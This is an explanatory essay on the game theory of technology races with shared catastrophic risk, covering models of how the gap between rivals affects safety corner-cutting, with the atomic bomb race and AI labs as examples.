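# Technology races with shared risks, and how the gap between rivals affects whether they race

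## Why a race with shared risks can leave every rival worse off

A technology race is a rivalry in which each side's gain depends on developing or deploying a technology before the other. The rivals may be states that want a weapon or firms that want a market. The winner keeps most of the gain, but if the technology goes wrong, the harm often reaches everyone, including rivals who had no part in the mistake. Economists call harm to others a negative externality when the party causing it does not count it as its own loss. A shared disaster is an accident or unintended outcome that harms all the rivals, whoever caused it.

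The atomic bomb is an early example. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) recall in *Safety Not Guaranteed* that at a secret meeting of physicists in Berkeley in the summer of 1942, Edward Teller calculated that a nuclear reaction might ignite the hydrogen in the oceans or the nitrogen in the air and destroy all complex life. His calculations were flawed, but the worry lasted until the first test in 1945. The United States went ahead partly because it feared that Nazi Germany was working on a bomb. In later, smaller cases, pathogens escaped several times from Soviet biological weapons laboratories, and criminals stole cyberweapons from the American government and used them around the world.

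Companies that develop artificial intelligence now face the same problem. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for "pacing the frontier", or slowing the growth of AI capabilities so that safety research and institutions can catch up. The heads of several rival firms voiced support for the idea, and more than 1,300 computer scientists signed an open letter asking the American government to back an international effort to develop the tools for such a slowdown. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) point to one obstacle, which is that each firm may think that if it slows down, a rival will press ahead.

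The leader is the rival with more knowledge or capability, the laggard is the one with less, and the gap is the distance between them. Researchers measure the gap in different units, so a "large" gap in one model need not be large in another. In *Racing to the Precipice*, by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), a team's score is its capability minus its level of safety, which runs from 0 to 1, and the highest score wins. The second team could therefore cancel a capability gap of 0.5 by lowering its safety level by 0.5. *Safety Not Guaranteed* has three levels of knowledge, and a leader starts one level ahead. Stafford and Trager (2022), in *The IAEA Solution*, count discoveries. Fudenberg and Koh's unit is the progress a firm makes in one unit of time at full speed.

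Enmity is how bad a rival's victory is for the loser, measured against a disaster that hits both. Armstrong and colleagues give a team's own success the value 1, a disaster the value 0 and a rival's success the value 1 − e, where e is enmity. A team does not mind who wins if e is 0, and finds a rival's success as bad as the disaster if e is 1. A team with enmity 0.6 values a rival's safe success at 0.4, the same as a project with a 40 percent chance of its own success and a 60 percent chance of disaster. Stafford and colleagues use the same scale moved down by one (0 for winning, −e for losing, −1 for disaster) and keep e below 1, so that each side would rather lose than suffer the disaster.

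An equilibrium is a set of strategies in which no player can gain by changing only their own strategy. An equilibrium doesn't have to be good for the players, so a race can be an equilibrium even if it leaves every rival worse off.

### Two sides, one choice

Suppose that two sides, A and B, can each either wait or deploy a new technology early, before they know how to make it safe. If both wait, each gets 0. If only one deploys early, it gains 6 and its rival loses 3. If both deploy early, each has an even chance of coming first, so each expects 1.5 from the contest, halfway between 6 and −3. Each early deployment also reduces both sides' payoffs by c, the expected harm from accidents. The table gives A's result first in each cell.

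| | B waits | B deploys early |
|---|---|---|
| A waits | 0, 0 | −3 − c, 6 − c |
| A deploys early | 6 − c, −3 − c | 1.5 − 2c, 1.5 − 2c |

Suppose c = 2. If B waits, A gets 4 by deploying and 0 by waiting. If B deploys, A gets −2.5 by deploying and −5 by waiting. A should therefore deploy in either case, and so should B, who faces the same payoffs. Both end up with −2.5, though they would have gotten 0 if both had waited.

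How far does this depend on the choice of c? Against a rival that waits, early deployment pays as long as 6 − c is above 0, that is, when c is below 6. Against a rival that deploys, it pays as long as 1.5 − 2c is above −3 − c, that is, when c is below 4.5. Below 4.5, then, early deployment is each side's best choice whatever the other does. The outcome is worse for both than mutual waiting once 1.5 − 2c falls below 0, which happens when c passes 0.75. (If accidents are cheaper than that, both sides race and both come out ahead.)

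In the range from 0.75 to 4.5, the race is a prisoner's dilemma, a game that Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher devised at the research organisation RAND in 1950. In the classic example, police question two suspects separately. Each suspect does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, but both would do better staying silent than betraying each other. In *The Tragedy of Productivity*, Dasdan (2026) identifies two conditions for this kind of dilemma. Each actor must do better by defecting, whatever the others do, and every actor must prefer general restraint to general defection. Dasdan proves that under these conditions, general defection is the only equilibrium when the game is played once. This holds even if no actor is malicious or misunderstands the danger.

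When c is between 4.5 and 6, the game becomes what game theorists call chicken, and each side now wants to deploy only if the other waits. At c = 5, a side that deploys alone gets 1 and its rival gets −8, while if both deploy, each gets −8.5. There are two pure-strategy equilibria. In each, one side deploys and the other waits, and each side prefers the equilibrium in which it deploys. The particular danger of chicken is that both sides may deploy because each expects the other to wait. Above 6, accidents harm the deployer so much that both sides wait.

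One early deployment causes 2c of expected damage, c to each side, but the side that decides to deploy counts only the damage to itself. The damage to its rival is an externality. Tan (2025) makes the same point about ruin in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*. If a catastrophe causes each of two players a loss of D, the total loss is 2D, so even a player who fully accounts for its own ruin deploys too soon.

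Suppose a court made each deployer pay the rival's share of the accident costs as well. A side would then gain from deploying early against a waiting rival only when c is below 3, and against a deploying rival only when c is below 2.25, half the previous thresholds. At c = 2 both sides would still deploy, because the court would have charged them for accidents but not for the 3 that the loser suffers from losing. If the court charged a sole deployer for that loss too, the deployer would go ahead only when c is below 1.5. A second deployment always leaves the two sides worse off in total, because it moves 4.5 from one side to the other and adds 2c in accident costs.

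The table assumes that each deployment brings its own accident cost, but other models don't. In *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) assume a single shared cost, which is the same whether one or both of two countries speed up. (Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that can stand in for human thinking at most or all tasks of economic or military importance.) With that change in the example, each side gets 1.5 − c when both deploy, and a side whose rival deploys always gains 4.5 by deploying too, no matter how large c is. When c is above 6, mutual waiting and mutual deployment are both equilibria, so each side would wait if it were sure the other would.

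This is a coordination game, often called a stag hunt, and some writers think it describes the AI race better. Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that the race to superintelligence is a "trust dilemma" rather than a prisoner's dilemma. A 2026 forum post, *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma*, finds that the same race is a prisoner's dilemma when the chance of disaster is low and a stag hunt when it is higher. Which version fits depends on the kind of accident. If two laboratories each leak a pathogen, the damage adds up, but humanity can go extinct only once. The claim that the harm from a shared disaster cancels out of each side's decision also depends on which of these two ways of counting is used.

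### Where the losses come from

Races waste value in three ways: duplicated research, shared accidents, and the harm that one side's victory does to the loser. The example has so far left out duplicated research. Two sides pay to find the same things, and one of them gets little for its money. Much of the economic literature on patent races is about this loss.

*The IAEA Solution* models two states pursuing a "transformative" AI, a breakthrough that permanently changes their strategic situation. Each state pays a fixed cost in every period in which it does research. A failure by either state, such as an accident with a newly deployed system, harms both. Once one state makes the breakthrough, the winner gains a benefit and the loser suffers a loss in every later period. Stafford and Trager cite the 2010 "Flash Crash" as an example of a failure that spreads well beyond those who caused it.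 Stock-trading algorithms set off a wave of selling that briefly destroyed more than a trillion dollars of wealth.

A side can avoid some of these losses by staying out of the race, but not others. A firm can stop paying for duplicated research, and staying out gives it a payoff of 0. Wasted research alone will therefore not leave a clear-sighted firm worse off than if there had been no race, though a joint project would have served both firms better. But an accident at the rival's laboratory, or the rival's victory, affects a side that stays out just as surely as one that takes part. Only harms like these can make it sensible to join a race at a loss.

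A race can therefore leave both sides worse off even when each side's accidents hurt only itself. Suppose the example is changed so that each deployer bears the whole cost c of its own accidents. A sole deployer then gets 6 − c and its rival gets −3. If both deploy, each gets 1.5 − c. The thresholds do not change, so each side still deploys whatever the other does when c is below 4.5. But once c passes 1.5, deploying leaves both below zero. At c = 3, for instance, each side gets −1.5, and stopping alone would lower its payoff to −3.

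Either shared accidents or harm to the loser is enough to create the trap. With neither, the winner gains 6, the loser gets 0, and each side expects 3 − c from a race. A side then deploys against a deploying rival only if 3 − c is above 0, so nobody races at a loss. If accidents are shared but losing still does no harm, the trap returns for values of c between 1.5 and 3.

Stafford and colleagues reach the same conclusion in an extension of their model in which disasters strike only the state that causes them. The harm the winner does to the loser can still drive both to take risks that leave them worse off than if they could commit to caution. Their historical example is the American military's rapid shift from biplanes to jets during the Second World War, when aviation accidents on American soil killed more than 15,000 people. When disasters strike only the state responsible, however, neither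 side has a reason to hurry to prevent its rival's disaster.

Richer models of firms produce the same result, which suggests that it doesn't depend on convenient numbers. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, find that above a critical market size, firms race even though achieving AGI has negative expected value for them. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, show that competition can bring deployment too early for society even where the same firms would have had the right incentives if they maximised their joint profit. In that case, the cause is plainly the firms' inability to choose together, not greed.

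### What a single table leaves out

The table describes a one-shot game, in which both sides choose once, at the same time, and then receive their payoffs. Armstrong and colleagues' model is also a one-shot game. In a dynamic race, the sides choose repeatedly as their positions change, which adds several important factors.

The table values waiting at 0, as if nothing happened in the meantime. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, knowledge accumulates, so a side that waits may learn something, and a side that knows more can deploy an equally powerful technology at less risk. Waiting can therefore be worth more than 0, provided that the rival does not win first.

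Discoveries also come by chance, so a lead, though valuable, is never completely safe. In Stafford and Trager's main illustration, a state that does research has a 40 percent chance of a discovery in each period. A laggard one discovery behind therefore has a 24 percent chance of drawing level in the next period, which is the chance that it succeeds (0.4) times the chance that the leader fails (0.6). Neither state knows which discovery will be decisive.

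With c = 2, a promise to wait is not credible in a single round, because breaking it brings 4 and keeping it brings 0. But suppose the two sides play the same game repeatedly and each follows a grim trigger strategy, cooperating until the first breach and racing in every round after it. Breaking the promise still brings 4 once, but then brings −2.5 in every later round. Each side therefore does better by keeping the promise if the chance of another round is always above about 62 percent. Abraham and colleagues add the standard warning that such cooperation breaks down when both sides know which round is the last.

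Whether a leader gains by slowing down can depend on how its rival responds. In a case that Fudenberg and Koh work out, a firm with a small lead slows down until its rival catches up. If the rival then slows down too, the leader is better off for having waited, but if the rival races on, the leader's expected profit is 0.3396 times its initial profit rate, compared with 0.3448 if it had never slowed.

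A technology race differs from repeated play of the game in the table, however, because its rounds are not alike. The breakthrough comes only once, and what one side learns today changes the odds tomorrow, so the gap between rivals matters. The result in the table depends on both sides having an even chance of winning. Suppose instead that the leader wins with a probability of 80 percent if both deploy, with c still equal to 2. The expected payoffs from the contest are then 4.2 for the leader and −1.2 for the laggard, which fall to 0.2 and −5.2 after accident costs of 4 each. If the laggard stays out, it gets −5, slightly better than racing, and the leader gets 4 by deploying alone.

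The laggard has dropped out, so there is one risky deployment instead of two, and each side's expected loss from accidents has fallen from 4 to 2. But while both sides would have welcomed an agreement to wait at even odds, the leader now prefers even an open race to mutual waiting, so the threat of a race would not make it keep a promise to wait. The example also treats every early deployment as equally risky. In reality, a side can choose how much safety work to skip, and its choice may depend on whether it is ahead, level or behind.

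Models that focus on the gap between rivals differ on its effect. Armstrong and colleagues find close races the most dangerous, because the leader gives up safety to stay ahead. Stafford and colleagues find that, where enmity is high, a laggard with a fair chance of winning can be more dangerous than an evenly matched rival, because it can win only by cutting corners on safety. Stafford and Trager find that when the rewards of coming first are high, rivals can avoid a race only if the gap is neither too large nor too small, since only then will the leader share some of its discoveries and the laggard give up its own research in return.

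## The view that close races are the most dangerous

A developer far ahead of its rivals can take time for safety work and still finish first, but one with a rival just behind may lose the race if it does the same. A close race can go wrong even if nobody is reckless, because the pressure to neglect safety falls on the leader, the developer most likely to build the technology.

*Racing to the Precipice* gives the simplest mathematical version of this argument. Armstrong and colleagues had AI in mind, but the model fits any race in which coming first is a large advantage. Each team has a fixed capability and chooses its safety level. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins, and only that team builds the technology. If the winner's safety level is s, the project succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster that ruins every team. If the enmity between teams is e,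 the winner's expected payoff is therefore s and each loser's is (1 − e)s.

### How the gap limits the leader's safety

Suppose two teams know each other's capabilities, and the leader is ahead by a gap of Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the runner-up has two options. It can accept defeat, which is worth (1 − e)s. Or it can undercut the leader by choosing a safety level just below s − Δ, which gives it the higher score and a payoff of almost s − Δ. Undercutting pays when

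s − Δ > (1 − e)s, which simplifies to s > Δ/e.

The leader wants to be as safe as it can without losing, so it chooses a safety level of s = Δ/e, where Δ is the gap and e is enmity, or full safety if the gap is at least as large as enmity. Armstrong and colleagues derive the same formula.

If the leader has a capability of 0.8 and the runner-up 0.5, the gap is 0.3. At enmity 0.6, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.3/0.6 = 0.5, so the race ends in disaster half the time. The runner-up would need a safety level below 0.2 to win, which would make winning worth slightly less than 0.2. Losing is worth 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2, so the runner-up gains nothing by undercutting the leader. If the leader chose 0.6 instead, the runner-up could win with a safety level just under 0.3, which would be worth more than the 0.24 it would get by losing. At enmity 1, the leader can choose a safety level no higher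 than 0.3 without giving the runner-up a reason to undercut it, and the chance of disaster rises to 70 percent.

In equilibrium, the runner-up in the first example chooses a safety level of 0.2, which makes the two scores equal (the leader wins ties). The runner-up builds nothing, so its carelessness does harm only through its effect on the leader, who would lose by choosing any safety level above 0.5.

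Both teams would be better off if the runner-up could credibly promise not to undercut the leader on safety. The leader would then choose full safety, which would raise its payoff from 0.5 to 1 and the runner-up's from 0.2 to 0.4. But the leader has no reason to believe the promise, because the runner-up could break it, win with a safety level just under 0.7, and get a payoff of almost 0.7 instead of 0.4.

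When the teams are exactly level, the winner's safety is 0 and disaster is certain. At enmity 0.6, two level teams could each expect a payoff of 0.7 if both chose full safety, but instead each gets 0. This is the most extreme form of the view, and it depends on the assumption that even the smallest advantage in score decides the race.

Under the formula, only a wider gap or lower enmity makes the winner safer. Advocates of a long national lead in AI rely on a wider gap. Bova, Müller and Harack (2021), in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, study how to lower enmity by having firms pledge in advance to give part of any enormous profits to good causes. Losing is then less bad, because some of the winner's gains go to things the loser also values. Suppose that in the example above both firms pledge half the prize, and that each regards the donations as 20 percent as bad as a disaster.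 By Bova and colleagues' formula, effective enmity falls from 0.6 to 0.33 and the leader's safety rises from 0.5 to 0.9. The leader's expected payoff rises from 0.5 to 0.81 and the runner-up's from 0.2 to 0.54, even though the winner gives away half the prize. The main difficulty is making a firm keep its pledge once it has become immensely powerful.

### More teams and more information

To find the average risk, Armstrong and colleagues draw each team's capability at random between 0 and a maximum, μ. When μ is high, capability matters much more than corner-cutting in deciding who wins. With n teams, the average gap between the top two is μ/(n + 1), so it shrinks as teams join. If all teams know each other's capabilities, and μ and enmity are both 1, the chance of disaster is 67 percent with two teams and 83 percent with five.

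Extra teams also raise the risk when no team knows any capability, even its own. They can lower it only when each team knows its own capability but not the others', because then only weak teams take large risks, and a weak team seldom wins against many others. In that case, at enmity 0.5 and μ = 5, going from two teams to five cuts the risk from 3 percent to 1.3 percent, but at μ = 2 the same change raises it from 19 to 44 percent.

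What the teams know about capabilities matters too. Armstrong and colleagues' formulas give these chances of disaster for two teams:

| Enmity | Maximum capability μ | Neither knows any capability | Each knows its own | Both know both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 75% | 83% | 83% |
| 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |

Complete ignorance is safest in every row. A team that doesn't know whether it is strong or weak has to choose its safety level for the average case. If it cuts safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning rather than losing is worth se. But it also takes on an extra risk ε in the half of cases where it would have won anyway. The gain and the loss balance at s = μ/(2e), which is a fairly high level of safety unless μ is small. A team that knows it is weak, or knows its rival is close, has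 a stronger reason to cut safety.

In 2013, Armstrong and colleagues thought that AI developers were nearly ignorant of their own capability, because they knew their resources but not how hard the problem was. This is much less true of a developer that can test its latest system against its rivals' products. For such developers, the practical question is whether each should also know the other's capability, and the last two columns of the table don't give a single answer.

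### When a small lead decides little

Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, take up this question and drop the assumption that the top score always wins. Their two states face the same trade-off between safety and performance, where performance is capability minus safety. But research involves luck, so the state with lower performance sometimes wins. If the two performance levels are k₁ and k₂, the first state wins with probability

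exp(m·k₁) / (exp(m·k₁) + exp(m·k₂)).

The decisiveness of the race, m, measures how strongly a lead in performance affects who wins. At m = 0, both states are equally likely to win, whatever their performance. A state with a performance lead of 0.1 wins 52 percent of the time at m = 1, 65 percent at m = 6 and 88 percent at m = 20. In the limit of infinite m, the better performer always wins, and the results for known capabilities match those of Armstrong and colleagues.

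Low decisiveness makes even a close race safer. Cutting safety still adds risk, but it hardly changes the odds of winning, so neither state has much reason to do it. Emery-Xu and colleagues prove that risk rises with decisiveness whenever the rival's capability is unknown, unless the risk is already zero. When both capabilities are public, they prove only that a perfectly decisive race is riskier than one decided by a coin toss. In their simulations of that case, risk climbs steeply at first as decisiveness (m) increases, then dips slightly once m is above 20.

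They compare the same three settings as Armstrong and colleagues: no information, private information (each state knows its own capability) and public information. Having no information is again always at least as safe as having private information. Moving from private to public information has two opposing effects. Some rivals discover that they are far apart, so the laggard has little to gain by cutting safety and the leader has room to be careful. Others discover that they are close, and each then cuts safety to get ahead.

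Which effect is stronger depends largely on decisiveness (m). Rivals who know they are nearly equal are very sensitive to m, because a small cut in safety matters a great deal to them when m is high and much less as it falls. Under private information, most of the danger comes from states that know they are weak but don't know how strong their rival is, and their choices change more slowly with m. In the main illustration, where enmity is 0.9 and capabilities range from 0 to 1.44, public information is safer than private information when m is below about 6 and more dangerous when m is above it.

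However, the difference may be small when decisiveness is high. For the same enmity and range of capabilities, Armstrong and colleagues' formulas put the risk in a perfectly decisive race at about 49 percent under either private or public information, against 20 percent if neither side knows anything about capabilities. The added risk from openness is clearer when the range of capabilities, μ, is wider. As μ grows, the chance of a close second falls in proportion to 1/μ, but the chance that two weak rivals meet, which is the main danger under private information, falls faster, in proportion to 1/μ².

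Emery-Xu and colleagues conclude that openness about capabilities helps early in a technology's development, when progress is uncertain, but can do harm in the final stages. They suggest the launch of Sputnik in October 1957 as an example of the harm. The US government had underestimated the Soviet satellite programme and was in no hurry. Once it saw how close the race was, it revived its own delayed project and reached orbit four months later.

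In the model so far, only the winner's work creates risk. In an extension, the loser's work does too, as it would if both sides ran hazardous tests during the race. Each state then gets only part of the benefit of its own caution, so it takes less care. With the same enmity and capabilities as before, a perfectly decisive race and no information, the risk rises from 20 percent when only the winner's safety counts to 56 percent when both sides' safety counts equally. The risk also rises when one state cares less about disaster, because its more careful rival lowers its own safety in response.

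A recent model of AI companies supports the idea that the danger comes from the chance to get ahead. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three labs that choose how much of their computing power to spend on making their models more capable. In the model, racing labs take 18 months to go from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, with a 75 percent chance of catastrophe during that period. A common rule that served the labs' joint interest would extend the period to 69 months and cut the chance to 4.1 percent. Removing only the contest for commercial leadership would eliminate more than 90 percent of that difference in risk.

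These figures are illustrative. Gan takes the 18 months and the 75 percent from a published scenario, then sets the strength of the contest so that the labs race at the assumed speed. This method attributes to the contest whatever the other forces don't account for. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25 percent, removing the contest first closes 69 percent of the difference, and the contest's average share over the two orders in which Gan removes the forces is 44 percent.

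One of Gan's results conflicts with the simple claim that small gaps are dangerous. If every lab immediately published its findings on capabilities, the labs would always be level, yet they would slow to the pace of the common rule, because no lab could get ahead and each would bear all of the risk that its research added. Gan notes that real publication is late and incomplete. Still, the result shows that a gap of zero is harmful only when a lab could gain a lead by being slightly less cautious.

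### The wartime race for the atomic bomb

The Allies raced Germany to build an atomic bomb, but Germany was much further behind than they believed. In June 1942 Arthur Compton, who ran the project's laboratory in Chicago, warned that if the Germans knew what the Americans knew, "they should be dropping fission bombs on us in 1943", a year before the American bombs were due. Wellerstein (2015), in *When did the Allies know there wasn’t a German bomb?*, points out that Compton had no intelligence on the German programme. He assumed that German scientists were as clever and well informed as his own colleagues, and the warning also helped his case for a faster American effort. Around the same time, the Germans were deciding that a bomb would take an immense effort that was beyond their means.

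The fear was reasonable given what the Allies knew. A German chemist had discovered fission, and Ord (2022) notes in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* that a German experimental reactor achieved net neutron production in April 1942, three months before an American one did. Germany also had the industrial means, since it spent more on its V-2 rockets than the United States spent on the bomb. Ord adds that signs of the American project slightly accelerated the German one.

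The Allies learned the truth gradually:

- By the end of 1943, British intelligence had concluded that the German programme was going nowhere. It had a spy inside Germany and could follow the physicist Werner Heisenberg's movements easily.
- In January 1944 General Leslie Groves, who directed the American project, agreed that a German atomic weapon was unlikely but refused to treat this as final.
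- In February 1944 Henry Stimson, the Secretary of War, told members of Congress that the United States was probably in a race with the enemy. By June he was speaking of the race in the past tense.
- In November 1944 Samuel Goudsmit, the scientific head of a mission that followed the Allied armies into Europe, concluded from captured documents that Germany had no bomb and was not likely to get one soon.

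The U.S. Army's *Alsos Mission seizes French government arsenal, September 1944* quotes Goudsmit as later calling this evidence "irrefutable". At the time, Wellerstein writes, even Goudsmit wanted further confirmation, and Groves seems to have remained unconvinced until the spring of 1945.

The first test was still eight months away when Goudsmit reached his conclusion, and the project carried on. According to Wellerstein, the only scientist to leave Los Alamos over it was the Polish physicist Joseph Rotblat, who sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve 1944. Rotblat recalls in *Rotblat Account* that the colleagues who stayed most often gave scientific curiosity as their reason. Some hoped the bomb would save American lives in the war with Japan, and others feared for their careers. He also says Groves remarked in March 1944 that the bomb's real purpose was to subdue the Soviets.

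By then the planners had other uses in mind. *Physicists and the 1945 Decision to Drop the Bomb* (Byers, 2002) cites minutes from May 1943 in which the project's military committee discussed a Japanese fleet as the first target. In March 1945 Groves recorded that he and the Under Secretary of War agreed that Germany's defeat would remove "the race element" but not "the necessity for going ahead". The United States tested a bomb in July and dropped two on Japan in August.

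Emery-Xu and colleagues use the history of the atomic bomb to illustrate decisiveness, or how much a small lead determines who wins a race. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium-235 needed for a bomb ranged from 44 tons to about a pound, and physicists in several countries were still publishing their results. By 1942 the Americans could forecast roughly how long the work would take, and they turned to secrecy and speed. The example fits the concept only loosely, because confidence that a bomb is possible isn't the same as a belief that a small lead will decide who gets it first.

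The case supports the first half of the argument about information better than the second. Belief in a close rival did push the Allies into a crash programme, and Albert Einstein said after the war that he would have done nothing for the bomb had he known that the Germans would fail. In the models, a side races only to win the prize before its rival does, so news that the Germans were far behind should have slowed the programme, but it did not. By 1944 the American project had a budget, a large staff and other purposes, and anyone who wanted to press on could point to the remaining doubt about Germany.

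Something similar happened with long-range missiles. According to Emery-Xu and colleagues, Nikita Khrushchev boasted in 1957 of Soviet missile production, hoping that the Americans would give up, and the Americans estimated that the Soviets had hundreds of missiles by 1959. In 1961 the United States learned that it had 40 missiles and the Soviet Union had 4, and by 1965 the United States had more than 1,000.

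Wartime secrecy also made the work less safe. Scientists checked whether a nuclear explosion could ignite the atmosphere, but nobody outside the project reviewed their work. Ord is uneasy about how far to trust such a check because of the Castle Bravo test in 1954. Los Alamos scientists expected an explosion of 5 megatons and got three times that, because they had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium was inert.

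Secrecy also failed to preserve the American lead. Spies probably sped up the Soviet bomb by one to two years, and Ord estimates that key ideas leaked from the British and American programmes within about two months to two years. He warns AI developers against planning to build a powerful system first and make it safe afterwards, because rivals would be too close behind to leave time for the safety work. If leads in important technologies are usually this short, most races are close, and the models' finding that close races are the most dangerous applies widely.

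### If rivals can watch and reply

The obvious objection to both models is that each side moves only once, so it cannot respond when it sees a rival cutting corners or pause until the technology is better understood. Armstrong and colleagues do imagine teams lowering their safety step by step in response to one another, but they calculate only where the process ends.

The chance to respond can change the result. In the earlier example, where the teams have capabilities of 0.8 and 0.5 and enmity is 0.6, the runner-up does better to hold back if the leader starts at full safety and can see and answer any cut before the race ends. If the runner-up undercuts, the leader lowers its own safety, and the two finish at the old equilibrium, where the runner-up gets 0.2. If it holds back, it gets 0.4. Its promise to hold back, which was worthless in the one-move game, therefore becomes believable. This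 fails if the runner-up can wait to cut safety until the leader has no time to respond, as in repeated play with a known last round.

In the model of Fudenberg and Koh, two firms choose their speed at every moment while safety knowledge advances steadily, and the risk of disaster depends on how far the more advanced firm is ahead of that knowledge. When the danger is great enough, there is an equilibrium in which level firms that have reached the limit of what is safe advance no faster than safety does. If one firm is behind, it races until it catches up, while the leader may run some distance past the limit and then pause. Here it is the gap that sets a firm racing, and a tie that allows restraint. (If the danger is low, both firms race even from a tie.)

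Information also has different effects in the two models. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, the teams are safest when they know nothing. Fudenberg and Koh find that restraint is harder to sustain when a firm can hide its newest capabilities until it releases them, because the firm can build a larger lead before its rival responds. Whether secrecy or openness is safer therefore depends on whether the rivals still have time to react to what they learn.

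A one-move game also leaves out the option of waiting to learn. Tan summarises the standard theory of investment, in which waiting becomes more valuable as the damage from a mistake grows, so a rational competitor should delay when uncertainty is great and failure would be serious. But waiting is worthwhile only if the opportunity is still there afterwards, which a leader can count on with a comfortable lead but not with a rival one step behind. This part of the objection therefore does little to weaken the view that close races are the most dangerous.

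Some experiments have studied races with repeated moves. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) describes a two-player game in which companies choose safe or unsafe development in each round. The race lasts at least five rounds and then has a 20 percent chance of ending after each one. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), people's unsafe choices followed their changing position in the race more than the level of risk or their own attitude to risk. That fits the general idea that position determines how cautious competitors are, but the pressure to be unsafe appeared in players who had fallen behind, whereas Armstrong and colleagues place it on the leader. Neither game tests how people behave when a disaster would hit everyone, because both make the risk private. In the first, for example, a setback can hit only the winner or tied winners.

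The one-move models are most plausible for the end of a race. Once a side is ready to deploy a system that would settle the contest, its rival may have no later round in which to punish it, and small differences in performance are likely to matter most. Earlier, rivals can still watch each other and respond, so a close race leaves more room for restraint than the formula Δ/e implies. Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest a model in which decisiveness changes during the race, and another in which states can stay out. In their present model both states must compete, so a laggard can't give up, and the laggard never becomes the main danger, as it can in the model of Stafford and colleagues.

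## The view that a capable laggard is more dangerous than an equal

A state that expects to lose a race has less reason to be careful than one that may still win safely. If it waits, its rival will probably finish first, so even a dangerous attempt with a small chance of success can look better than no attempt. If it caught up, it could try for the same result at much less risk. On this view, a race between equals can be safer than one in which a rival is slightly behind.

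In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, still a draft in November 2022, Stafford and colleagues build their model around this choice. They find that a gap can be worse than a tie, depending on how much the rivals fear each other's victory and how much the laggard can do with what it already knows.

### The rules of the race

Two states compete for a decisive military or political advantage, which goes to the first to deploy a new technology successfully. Each has a knowledge level of 1, 2 or 3. In every period, each state sees both levels and decides whether to wait or deploy. A state at level 1 can build only a weak version of the technology, while a state at level 2 can also build a stronger one. At the end of the period, each state has a fixed chance of moving up a level, whether it waited or deployed.

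An attempt can succeed, cause a disaster or fail harmlessly, and the race continues only after a harmless failure. The risk of disaster depends on how far the deployed version falls below the most powerful one the state can build. Deploying the most powerful version ("full" deployment) is equally risky at levels 1 and 2, because in both cases the state has only just learned to make it. A state at level 2 that deploys the weak version ("partial" deployment) runs a smaller risk of disaster. The chance of a harmless failure depends only on the version, and is lower for the strong one. A state that reaches level 3 has mastered the technology and wins at once, without risk.

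If both states deploy in the same period, the one with the stronger version goes first, and the other gets a turn only if the first attempt fails harmlessly. If the versions are equally strong, a coin toss decides who goes first.

A "version" can also be a way of using a weapon. President Eisenhower gave American commanders in Europe advance authority to use nuclear weapons against a Soviet invasion. This improved their chances of stopping an invasion if communications broke down, but Eisenhower knew it also raised the risk of an unintended nuclear war.

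The payoffs are 0 for winning, −e for losing and −1 for a disaster. Research doesn't itself reduce a player's payoff, so the only drawback of waiting is that the rival may act or learn first. Stafford and colleagues consider strategies that depend only on the current knowledge levels, which rules out grim triggers and other punishments for past behaviour. Where several equilibria exist, they choose the one with the lowest risk of disaster, though real rivals might fail to coordinate on it.

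### When the laggard gambles

The calculation below is worked from the paper's rules. The full risk is 0.11, the partial risk 0.01 and the chance that the strong version fails harmlessly 0.75, all of which Stafford and colleagues use in their own comparison of ties and gaps. The weak version fails harmlessly with probability 0.87. Learning is so slow that it can be ignored at first. Each attempt then has these possible results:

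| Attempt | Success | Disaster | Harmless failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| State at level 1, weak version | 2% | 11% | 87% |
| State at level 2, weak version | 12% | 1% | 87% |
| State at level 2, strong version | 14% | 11% | 75% |

Suppose the leader is at level 2, the laggard is at level 1, and the leader deploys the weak version in every period until the race ends. If the laggard stays out, the race ends in victory for the leader with probability 12/13 and in disaster with probability 1/13, so the laggard's expected payoff is −(0.12e + 0.01)/0.13.

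If the laggard deploys too, its attempts are just as likely as the leader's to end the race, so half of all endings will be its own doing. Those endings are worth −0.11/0.13 to the laggard, since 11 in 13 of them are disasters and the rest are victories worth 0. Joining in therefore pays when

0.11 < 0.12e + 0.01, which simplifies to e > 0.10/0.12, or about 0.83.

The 0.10 is the extra risk of disaster when the laggard, rather than the leader, makes an attempt, and the 0.12 is the chance of defeat that the laggard avoids by making it. The laggard makes the attempt once a defeat is more than 83 percent as bad as a disaster, even though its attempt is more than five times as likely to end in disaster as in success.

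At enmity 0.9, the average of the two states' risks is 0.06 per attempt, so the race ends in disaster with probability 0.06/0.13, or about 46 percent. In a tie, both states are at level 2 and deploy the weak version, and the probability of disaster is 0.01/0.13, or about 8 percent. The next table also shows the outcome if the laggard could bind itself to stay out.

| At enmity 0.9 | Disaster | Leader wins | Laggard wins | Leader's payoff | Laggard's payoff |
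|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gap, laggard gambles | 46% | 46% | 8% | −0.53 | −0.88 |
| Gap, laggard stays out | 8% | 92% | 0% | −0.08 | −0.91 |
| Tie (either state may win) | 8% | 46% | 46% | −0.49 | −0.49 |

The gamble raises the laggard's payoff by only 0.03 and lowers the leader's by 0.45. This is an extreme case of a negative externality, because a disaster would be only slightly worse for the laggard than what it already expects, but would take nearly everything from the leader. The leader would even be slightly better off if the laggard caught up.

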